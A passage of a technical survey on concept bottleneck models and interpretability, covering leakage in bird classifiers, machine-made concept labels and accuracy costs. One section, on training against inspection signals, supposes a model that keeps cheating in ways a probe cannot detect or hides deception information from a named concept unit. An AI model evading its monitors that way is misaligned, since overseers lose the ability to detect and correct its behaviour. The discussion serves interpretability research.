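Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the true per-image labels. The best of three types reached 37.5% accuracy, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The researchers call 37.5% the centre of a reference band, not a strict limit. The labels contain errors, and yes-or-no labels omit visible details such as how curved a beak is. A model could legitimately do better by using such details, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

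To look for one, they trained linear classifiers to identify the species from a model's concept scores alone. They compared a concept embedding model, a jointly trained bottleneck, and a restricted model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image and is trained only on concept labels. The table gives each classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own answer | From concept scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
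|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Restricted | Class-level | – | 42.8 | 46.0 |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Joint bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Restricted | Per-image | – | 25.2 | 21.8 |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model's own answers were about 15 percentage points more accurate than answers based on its visible scores. A classifier given the model's internal concept vectors closed this gap, reaching 68.6% accuracy. The joint bottleneck had a much smaller gap, but its scores still identified more species than the true labels did.

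Most image networks can use the whole photograph to score each concept. To find out how species information gets into the scores, the researchers took one model design and limited each feature to a patch of the photograph. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, and with smaller patches it fell to 32% and then 16%. Most of the species information had therefore come from outside the patch.

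The drop from 72% to 43% reflects more than a change in leakage. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, because some shapes and patterns don't fit in a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than patch size. The 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, but this may be partly a coincidence, because different patch sizes gave quite different results.

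Training on species labels had a clearer effect. When the researchers added it to the model with 33-pixel patches, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while the scores' accuracy on the concepts themselves fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Some of the information in a score may not be specific to its concept. An ordinary bottleneck scores a concept by taking the dot product of an image vector and a concept vector, so the score depends on both vectors' lengths and the angle between them. In an ordinary model, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. A long image vector can therefore raise the scores of many concepts at once, even if the image matches none of them especially well.

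### Covering the wing

If a score for "red wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept describes and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area.

In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part of the image lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the species prediction changed in 19.4% of cases, and a person could have learned little from the concept scores about why.

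The restricted model responded more strongly. Its scores fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than with a random blur. But its scores run from −1 to 1, a different scale from the other model's, so it isn't safe to compare the two models' drops directly. The restricted model also often relied on the wrong part of the bird. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

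The labels seem to be largely responsible. For each concept, the researchers found the patch with the highest score and checked whether it was near the right body part. With class-level labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and under class-level labels the species determines every concept. For tail and leg concepts, the figure was below 10% with either kind of label.

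If a model predicts a hidden yellow belly from the head, the name "yellow belly" can mean two things. A user may read it as a report of what is visible in the picture, while the unit has learned to predict whether the species usually has a yellow belly. One could defend the prediction, since the bird probably does have one and a field guide would support the same inference. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, but they argue that a user who inspects the belly and changes the score would be correcting something the model didn't use.

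The same ambiguity could affect language models. Steerling-8B's concept labels apply to chunks of about 150 tokens, so, like class-level labels, each one covers a whole group. If legal texts often mention dates, the unit for "legal text" could respond partly to dates and still match the labels.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete. An independently trained bottleneck with 22 of the bird concepts identified 47.6% of the species. A model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

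He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The leftover part of the representation must hold nearly all the useful information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must be in the component that a correction changes. In the red wing example, a model with benign leakage could score both birds at 0.95 for "red wing" and use a separate unit to distinguish the species. Correcting "red wing" would not change that unit.

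To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss like the one Marcou and colleagues used, which penalises wrong answers after full correction. For each species, he then compared the five units with the largest weights in the leaky model and in an independently trained bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent bottlenecks trained from different random seeds. A leaky model trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck. So the extra loss made the final layer use the named concepts much as a conventional bottleneck does.

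The argument is convincing for information stored beside the named units but weaker for information hidden inside them, because a model with 500 unnamed units doesn't need to encode extra information in a named unit's exact value, such as 0.95 versus 0.85. Espinosa Zarlenga's measure of concept accuracy also relies on class-level labels, which a model can match by recognising the species. He concedes that some leaky models can't be corrected, and that leakage can make corrections less effective on unusual data.

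Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be useful when concepts are missing, but they want researchers to find out where a model's extra accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts. Their results also show that whether a list of concepts counts as complete can depend on the labels. Every species in CUB has its own pattern of class-level labels, so the 112 concepts identify the species perfectly, but a classifier using per-image labels for the same concepts reaches only 37.5% accuracy.

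### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. Both red-winged birds then get a 1, and the code disappears. Researchers call the rounded scores hard and the unrounded ones soft. Havasi and colleagues found that hard scores made corrections reliable, but that ordinary hard models were less accurate than the best soft ones. One reason is that ordinary hard models usually predict each concept separately, so they can't learn that fur and scales rarely occur together. Havasi and colleagues therefore predicted the concepts in sequence, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.

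Rounding removes the information in small differences between scores, but not the information in the overall pattern of answers. In the audit, when the concept embedding model and the joint bottleneck had trained on class-level labels, rounding their scores reduced the accuracy with which species could be recovered from them by less than one percentage point. Mahinpei and colleagues tried meaningless yes-or-no concepts that divided pictures of digits at random. As they added more of these concepts, a classifier became better at telling odd digits from even ones, because the answers to enough arbitrary questions can together describe a picture quite well.

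In independent training, the final layer learns from true concept values, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in the predicted scores. This prevents the failure in the red wing example, where the final layer had learned to treat 0.85 as a sign of the second species. But the scores can still contain that information, and another classifier trained on them can recover it. Independent training also doesn't ensure that the model uses the wing to predict "wing pattern".

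A third option is to penalise units for carrying information about each other. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which makes the units uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from units meant for other concepts. Uncorrelated units can still be related in more complicated ways, and Steerling-8B's independence loss has the same weakness. They recommend penalising mutual information instead, but only when the concepts are independent. Black wings and black tails often occur on the same birds, so accurate scores for the two should be related, and a strong penalty would make at least one of them less accurate.

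None of these methods fixes a label that means something different from its name. Per-image labels helped with this problem in the audit, but they require someone to examine every picture and are noisier when only one person does it.

### Training on the signal that people inspect

Leakage happens when training puts extra information into a named unit. A forum post about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B objected more broadly that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions." The post calls such training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it.

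To take the simplest case, suppose a separate probe detects when a model is cheating on a task, and developers train the model to keep the probe's reading low. The model might stop cheating, or keep cheating in a way the probe doesn't detect. Either change lowers the reading, so the probe is no longer good evidence about cheating.

In Steerling-8B, by contrast, the concepts are part of the computation rather than a separate display. Guide Labs explains that they feed into the token scores through a linear path, so each prediction splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts. A concept with a nonzero contribution therefore has a causal effect on the token scores, which answers the objection for the last step.

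Knowing a unit's exact contribution to the output doesn't show that a unit called "legal text" represents only legal text. If its activation is 0.9 in contracts and 0.6 in court judgments, and the difference helps the model choose between "party" and "defendant", the reported contributions would be exact, but the name would leave out part of the reason for the choice. Putting a unit on the path to the output may even make it more likely to carry such extra information, which is why Madsen and colleagues used true labels during part of training.

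The linear path also covers only the last step of the computation. The transformer could compute an answer from information that none of the concepts represent, then activate "legal text" because the answer is legal language.

How worrying this is depends on what the training rewards. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards recognising what a text is about, which creates no obvious pressure to hide information. If developers trained the model to keep a concept such as "deception" inactive while still rewarding deceptive answers, the training could push that information into other units, even though the arithmetic at the last step would still be exact.

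### Tests that could settle the question

Saralajew and colleagues recommend that researchers publish how accurately a model's concept scores can predict species, along with how accurately the true concept labels can. Comparing the two figures would reveal much of the leakage, but it wouldn't show whether the extra information is legitimate visual detail or an unrelated clue.

Edited pictures could test whether a named unit carries only what its name says. Researchers would change only the colour of a bird's wing, then change the head and background but leave the wing alone. If the "red wing" unit carries only what its name says, its score should change after the first edit and barely move after the second. Several people should label each picture, so that one worker's mistake doesn't count against the model. A bottleneck that passed this test on species it hadn't seen in training would be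 strong evidence that named units can be both accurate and specific.

For a language model, researchers could collect passages that readers agree are equally legal in style, then replace the "legal text" unit's activation on each passage with the group's average. If the model's predictions became much worse, the unit would be carrying information that its name doesn't cover. If they barely changed, the unit might still carry extra information, but the model would be making little use of it.

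## What concept labels cost and whether machines can supply them

Per-image labels fixed some of the bird models' problems, but somebody has to look at every picture to produce them. Labeling 10,000 images for 100 concepts takes a million yes-or-no judgments. At five seconds each, one person would need about 1,390 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time work. Asking three people about each picture, so that one person's mistakes matter less, would triple the hours.

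The CUB dataset contains judgments on 312 attributes for each of 11,788 bird photographs, about 3.7 million in all. The x-ray models of Koh and colleagues needed only about 364,000 judgments, but radiologists had to make them. A birdwatcher could label CUB's 200 species instead of its photographs with only 22,400 judgments for 112 concepts, but those labels would describe the species rather than what each photograph shows.

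The table compares what people have to supply under each approach. It assumes 200 examples for each probe, ten generative factors, and a test set of 500 images.

| Approach | What people supply | Amount for 10,000 images and 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with human labels | Every concept for every image | 1,000,000 judgments |
| Concept bottleneck with machine labels | Every concept for the test images | 50,000 judgments |
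| Probes on a trained model | Examples of each concept | 20,000 judgments |
| Disentanglement with a few labels | Every factor for 100 images | 1,000 values |
| Disentanglement without labels | A description of each unit after training | 10 descriptions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A description of each feature after training | Often thousands of descriptions |

### A hundred labelled pictures

Researchers who trained 12,000 disentanglement models in 2019 found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) asked how many labels would be enough. They trained more than 52,000 models on four image datasets with known factors, but used the true factor values for only 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images is 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D, the smallest of the four datasets. Because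 dSprites has five factors, labeling 100 of its images takes 500 values.

One way to use the labels is to train 36 models without them, compute a disentanglement score for each model on the labelled pictures, and keep the best. With 100 labelled pictures, the mutual information gap already agreed well with most of the scores computed on 10,000 other pictures. A score that requires training classifiers was less reliable. In Cars3D, for example, the type of object takes 183 values, so 100 pictures can't include them all.

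The labels can also go into training. Locatello and colleagues assign a unit to each factor and add the loss

−Σ [z_i log σ(r_i) + (1 − z_i) log(1 − σ(r_i))]

where z_i is the value of factor i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, r_i is the mean value of unit i, and σ maps that value to a number between 0 and 1. If a square's size is 0.8 on this scale, the loss for the size unit is lowest, at 0.50, when σ(r_i) is also 0.8. It rises to 0.69 when σ(r_i) is 0.5. Like concept labels, these factor labels count against rotated solutions and give each unit a name.

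In 70.5% of comparisons with 100 labelled pictures, training on the labels worked better than using them only to choose a model. An encoder trained on the labelled pictures alone did worse than either method, so the unlabelled pictures helped.

The labels don't have to be precise. Sorting each factor into at most five ranges or giving each label a 10% chance of being random did little harm. When only two factors had labels, training on 100 pictures was no better than using those pictures to choose a model. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors roughly instead of fewer factors accurately.

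This is a very large saving, although all 36 models must be trained before one can be chosen. The bigger limitation is that all four datasets come with a complete list of factors. Someone labelling street photographs would first have to decide what the factors are. Locatello and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach doesn't suit data that people can't interpret, which would include the gene sequences for which disentanglement seemed most useful. But they point out that a researcher who picks the model with the best-looking traversals is also providing supervision, and they want researchers to disclose this in their papers.

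### Adding concepts to a trained model

Researchers can add a concept bottleneck to a trained model. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou keep a trained encoder fixed and learn a concept activation vector for each concept from example images. They project the encoder's representation onto these vectors to get the concept scores. Although the encoder was trained without these concepts, a linear layer predicts the answer only from their scores.

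The example images can come from another dataset that already has concept labels. If the encoder is CLIP, researchers don't need example images, because CLIP represents images and text in the same space. They can use its representation of the word "striped" as the vector for stripes.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) extends this to encoders that were not trained on text. The language model GPT-3 lists concepts that help to recognise each class. CLIP then scores how well each image matches each concept's name, and a new layer on top of the fixed encoder learns to reproduce these scores. To make the million judgments, CLIP would process 10,000 images and 100 names, then quickly compare two vectors for each judgment.

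"Label-free" refers only to the concepts, since the final layer still needs class labels to classify anything. Someone who only wants to read concepts from a self-supervised encoder doesn't need that layer.

GPT-3 writes its list from general knowledge, without looking at the data. For text classifiers, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead have a small language model write topics for each text, then group similar topics into concepts. They add the concepts gradually, while a temporary side channel supplies information the concepts don't yet capture. When the side channel's share of the prediction stops falling, they stop adding concepts and remove the channel. The finished classifiers used only 9 to 16 concepts, but their concept-detection scores ranged from about 50% to 85%, even when measured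 against machine-made labels.

### Taking the concepts from the model itself

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, noticed that concept lists written in advance can also include concepts that images can't show. For photographs of skin lesions, language models proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch". The researchers' method, M-CBM, looks for concepts that the trained model has already learned. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the model's activations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names each feature from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't.

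De Santis and colleagues regard each name as only a guess about what its feature responds to, so they don't use the features directly as concept scores. GPT-4.1 also labels about 1,000 images per concept, roughly half of which activate the feature, and they train a new concept layer on these labels. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the new layer's scores. If a feature responds to something slightly different from its name, training on the labels brings the new concept score closer to what the name describes.

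Naming costs about 2 cents per concept and labelling about 14 cents. The table's accuracy figures for the two bottlenecks come from models in which, on average, about five concepts account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score.

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in M-CBM | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Approximate cost of naming and labelling | $44 | $12 | $424 |
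| Accuracy of the original model | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy of M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy of a label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

At these prices, a million judgments would cost about $140. The cost is this low partly because GPT-4.1 labels a grid of 25 images at a time. Showing it one image at a time would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

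De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with CUB's human labels for 293 attributes, using 25 photographs for each. The two agreed 65.9% of the time when GPT-4.1 was given only the attribute's name and 69.5% when it was also given example pictures. Agreement rose to 74.0% when it saw the photographs one at a time. Some disagreements are probably due to mistakes in the human labels, and newer models may do better.

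When a concept is rare, even a moderate error rate can make most of its positive labels wrong. In a related test that included some misleading example pictures, GPT-4.1 reported an attribute in about 20% of ordinary photographs that lacked it according to the human labels. At that rate, if 50 out of 1,000 photographs showed the attribute, the other 950 would produce about 190 false positive labels, compared with at most 50 correct ones. M-CBM reduces this problem by drawing half of the images from those that activate the feature.

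We can't judge whether a bottleneck's labels are right from its accuracy. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label the images with them. The real names gave higher accuracy only when each decision relied on a few concepts. With ten or more, the random phrases worked about as well.

One way to reduce labeling makes this worse. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which a language model proposed it, so a positive label nearly reveals the class. Models trained this way on random phrases came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

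Accuracy also depends on the labelling model. When De Santis and colleagues used the open model InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds and from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 gave many features similar, generic names, so merging duplicates left 1,768 ImageNet concepts instead of 2,648. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a related method that also uses a multimodal model to name and score concepts extracted from a trained representation.

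### Right answers from wrong concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether bottlenecks added to trained models measure the concepts they are named after. The paper defines a concept layer as faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images it is meant for. This is a different requirement from describing what the model computes.

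They first replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, and bottlenecks with the same number of real concepts did only slightly better. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the random "concepts" are

c₁ = h₁ + 2h₂

c₂ = 3h₁ − h₂

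Then h₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and h₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7. The final layer can recover the whole representation from the two scores, whatever we name them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts directly on drawings of objects whose shape, colour and texture they knew, such as a red striped square. They trained a final layer on the concept scores as usual, then replaced it with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

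| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of concept scores | Accuracy with a trained final layer | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for the same kind of drawing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels for very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
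| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained final layer was almost always right, even when the concept scores were poor. Grounding DINO scored 0.85 even though it often failed to detect concepts that were present. A labeller that marks most concepts absent can be right about most of them and still miss the ones that identify the object.

Random errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that wrong labels don't mislead the concept layer if

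average of (label − truth) × activation = 0

for every activation in the encoder. Suppose a labeller reports boats in 20 of 100 pictures that have none, all of them pictures of water, and one activation is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.2, so training teaches the "boat" score to respond to water. If the labeller instead made ten false reports and missed ten real boats, all in pictures of water, the average would be zero.

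Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest checking concept labels borrowed from another dataset by training a classifier to tell that dataset's pictures from the new ones. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the more errors the concept layer made, with a correlation above 0.9. The check is useful because it requires no concept labels for the new pictures. Their measure of systematic error is less convincing by itself, because it ranked Grounding DINO ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 even though Grounding DINO did far worse than either with the fixed rule.

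Simple shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these labelling models were trained on, so the failures may be milder on ordinary images. The experiment also didn't include M-CBM. But it shows that a bottleneck can classify nearly perfectly while its concept scores are often wrong, and users couldn't detect this from the final accuracy.

### The Atlas library

Nobody could label a language model's training data by hand. Steerling-8B's training data contain about 11 billion chunks of text, and checking each one for 33,732 concepts would take about 370 trillion judgments.

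Researchers at Guide Labs built Atlas to do this automatically. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks and had the language model Mistral Small write tags for each chunk, typically 10 to 15. They then grouped 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Almost all the concepts came from this process, but just over a hundred, such as labels for tone, came from fixed lists. Finally, they trained a much smaller model to assign the concepts and ran it on all 11 billion chunks.

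Mistral Small also rated how well the labels fitted the text, from 1 to 5. The tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the smaller model's labels averaged only 2.94. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 or higher as a success, though a 2 can mean a surface-level mention.

Mistral Small was partly evaluating its own output, but its scores probably weren't too high, since people who rated samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher. However, those samples covered the tags and the concepts derived from them, not the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B trained on. The ratings also cover only the concepts that were assigned, so they don't measure how many were missed.

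The Guide Labs researchers ran a separate human study to find out whether the names make sense to people. For each concept, they listed words that are unusually common in its chunks, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in chunks with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency overall. A word that is 50 times as common in chunks about contracts as in the whole collection has a lift of 50 for that concept.

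Nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and wrote their own names. They judged the words a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists, without knowing each name's source. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human names 3.50. Names taken from similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the annotators weren't approving every plausible-sounding name.

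That comparison covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. It also somewhat favored Mistral Small, which had seen 50 to 100 tags for each concept when it wrote the names, while the people had only the word lists. Still, the result is good evidence that a language model can name a coherent group of texts. It doesn't show that the smaller model labels chunks correctly, and Guide Labs says users may still need to check individual concepts or subject areas.

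### What people still have to do

Checking machine labels takes much less work than producing labels by hand. If a labeller is wrong about 10% of the time, roughly 140 randomly chosen judgments are enough to estimate its error rate for one concept to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Checking 100 concepts would take 14,000 judgments, or about 19 hours at five seconds each. Rare concepts need extra examples because they seldom appear in a random sample. The same check for all of Atlas would take 4.7 million judgments, and each would take longer because reading a passage is slower than glancing at a picture.

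The checkers also have to look for patterns in the errors, because errors confined to pictures of water do more harm than the same number scattered at random.

Machines are least likely to help with labelling specialist concepts or concepts that no person has described. A general image-text model may not recognise the tissue patterns that matter to a pathologist, so users of Path Foundation might still have to pay pathologists for labels. M-CBM takes concepts from the trained model, so it doesn't need a list of them in advance, but the concepts still have to be named. De Santis and colleagues mention a study that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If a model has learned a concept that no person has described, a labelling model will probably give it the name of the most similar familiar concept.

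### Comparing human and machine labels

The most direct way to test whether machine labels can replace human ones would be to train the same concept bottleneck twice, once on labels from several experts and once on machine labels, and compare both models' concept scores with the judgments of other experts. Medical images would be a demanding case, because mistakes matter and general models may lack the concepts. The test set should include rare concepts and pictures that separate things that usually occur together, such as boats and water. If the machine-labelled model did as well on those pictures, there would be little reason to pay for a million human judgments.

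For Atlas, people could read a few thousand random chunks and mark which of a few hundred randomly chosen concepts are present in each. Comparing their answers with the automatic labels would show which concepts the automatic annotator misses and which it assigns wrongly.

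## What each approach costs in model performance

Machine labels make a concept layer much cheaper to train, but the layer may still make the model perform worse. Many researchers expect it to, because a model that has to compute with readable parts has fewer ways to fit its data. The evidence suggests that the drop in performance depends on the kind of data and on how much of the computation has to be readable.

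### Rudin's argument against a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past arrests. On such data, she argues, logistic regression or a short list of rules usually performs about as well as a neural network if the data is properly prepared. For example, three rules based only on age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

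She adds that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses a benefit of readable models. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, fixing the data problems they found that way, and retraining. Their most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

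The first part of this argument doesn't apply well to unsupervised models. People train these models on pixels and text because nobody has a table of meaningful features to use instead. A logistic regression on Path Foundation's 384 numbers would be as simple as the models Rudin recommends, but its inputs would have no names. For images, she makes the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability needn't reduce accuracy.

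Her point about improving the data carries over better. When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used a post-hoc tool to read the model's activations and traced the problem to faulty training data. This benefit therefore doesn't require built-in interpretability.

Making a model interpretable may not have to reduce its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that many models with different internal structures can be about equally accurate on the same data. If some of those models are interpretable, training could in principle find one without losing accuracy, but whether it does so in practice has to be tested.

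### Accuracy and correct concepts

In Koh and colleagues' original experiments, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than a standard model on x-rays and somewhat less accurate on birds. But a model can stay accurate by using its concepts wrongly, so final accuracy can understate the harm to performance.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) trained models to select a few active concepts for each photograph in the CUB bird dataset. They then used the per-image labels for all 312 attributes to calculate precision, the share of active concepts that the labels marked as present. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP, and others learned them from CUB's labels. The table compares two ways of selecting concepts, one that penalises the number of active concepts and one that learns a probability of switching each concept on.

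| Source of concept scores | Selection method | Species accuracy | Precision | Active concepts per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Penalty on number | 83.2% | 0.153 | 51 |
| CLIP | Learned probability | 76.4% | 0.182 | 14 |
| CUB labels | Penalty on number | 80.0% | 0.339 | 49 |
| CUB labels | Learned probability | 77.5% | 0.538 | 11 |

The most accurate model activated about 51 concepts per photograph, of which about eight were right. Two birds shown in the paper have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so an attribute picked at random would be right about 9% of the time. The model in the last row activated about 11 concepts and got six of them right, but was 5.7 percentage points less accurate at identifying species.

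That difference isn't due only to having correct concepts, since only one of the two models learned from CUB's labels. It is fairer to compare the two models that both learned from those labels. Switching to the second selection method raised precision from 0.339 to 0.538 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The true precision may be higher for both models, because CUB's annotators also made mistakes.

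A model can also stay accurate by relying on a side channel. Debot and Marra measure this reliance by replacing the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the input, then scoring the model by the fraction of answers that stay the same. A lower score means more reliance. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task for which the named concepts were sufficient.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the predictions made with and without the side channel's information. In a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was young, the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. This drop is very small, but high accuracy is also easier to reach on this task because about three quarters of the celebrities in the collection are labelled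 "young".

The loss in performance was much larger when the model had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identified both digits, which was all the information the task required. Models with a simple, readable final step were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. Models that used a neural network as the final step could be both, but that step was then unreadable.

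### Learning from an opaque teacher

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The teacher was an ordinary linear classifier on the same image encoder. Its probabilities carry more information than a label. For a photograph of a leopard, for instance, it might give "jaguar" a much higher probability than "teapot".

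Tapli and colleagues first had to make accuracy depend on what the concepts meant. Purely linear models can do well with meaningless concepts, as did the bottlenecks that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested. With random strings of letters as concepts, Tapli and colleagues' linear models reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores made meaningless concepts much less useful, and accuracy fell by about 25 points when random words replaced relevant concepts.

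With relevant concepts, distillation raised the nonlinear model's accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with the teacher's 91.30%. On the scene dataset Places365, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with the teacher's 47.33%. Distillation closed about 35% of the gap with the teacher on ImageNet100 and 13% on Places365. The teacher influenced only the final layer, so the gains came from making better use of unchanged concept scores.

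The size of the gap also depends on the models that supply the representation and the concept labels. For DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, the concept model was 0.5 points less accurate than a linear classifier on ImageNet100 when CLIP supplied the labels, and 3.4 points less accurate when SAIL, another image-text model, supplied them. CLIP's labels may describe the pictures better, or they may leak more information about the class, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

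### Reconstruction as β rises

For disentangled models, the usual measure of cost is reconstruction error. We can calculate how it grows with β if the data are normally distributed and the encoder and decoder are linear. Suppose a factor contributes variance v to the picture, independently of the other factors, and the decoder assumes noise of variance s². In the best model, the average squared error for that factor is

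error = min(v, βs²)

The error grows in proportion to β until it reaches v. At that point the unit no longer carries information about the factor, and the decoder always outputs the factor's average value.

Suppose horizontal and vertical position each contribute a variance of 4, size contributes 0.9, and colour contributes 0.2, for a total variance of 9.1. Let s² be 0.1.

| β | Total squared error | Variance reconstructed | Factors still represented |
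|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 95.6% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 84.6% | 3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 65.9% | 2 |

At β = 4 the model stops encoding colour, and at β = 10 it stops encoding size as well. Someone who looked only at the remaining units might find them easy to name and not notice that colour and size were missing.

Real encoders aren't linear, so these percentages only illustrate the pattern. But setting β to 4 also shut off units in models trained on dSprites.

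Penalising only the dependence between units, as FactorVAE does, reduces the drop in performance. Models trained on pairs of pictures usually did best with no extra compression. Much of the drop in β-VAE's performance may therefore come from using compression as a substitute for information about the factors.

How much a reconstruction error matters depends on what the model is used for. Someone who only wants to sort squares by position doesn't need their colour, but the makers of a general-purpose encoder don't know which details its users will need.

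### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original model's performance unchanged, but researchers can measure how much it misses by running the model with its reconstructions in place of the activations. They often report the result as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activations.

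This percentage can make the damage look smaller than it is. If the three losses are 2.5, 2.65 and 10, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss, but the remaining increase of 0.15 is 6% of the original loss. In Madsen and colleagues' ordinary next-token models, the lowest achievable loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. At that rate, we would expect a 6% higher loss from a model trained with 2.6 times less compute.

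OpenAI reported a larger effect in 2024. When its researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This figure doesn't apply to autoencoders in general, because the increase in loss varies with the layer, the total number of features and the number that are active.

This drop in performance doesn't affect GPT-4's users, because they use the original model. It matters to anyone relying on the explanation, since the behaviour they care about may depend on what the autoencoder missed. Adding the missing part back would restore the original loss exactly, and Steerling-8B's residual plays the same role. A fair comparison of the two approaches would therefore include the missing part in both or leave it out of both.

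### Steerling-8B's scaling study

Madsen and colleagues offer the most direct evidence about the cost of concepts in language models. They trained four families of models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. For each of four compute budgets, they trained several sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total compute stayed about the same. They estimated the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted

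L*(C) = a · C^α

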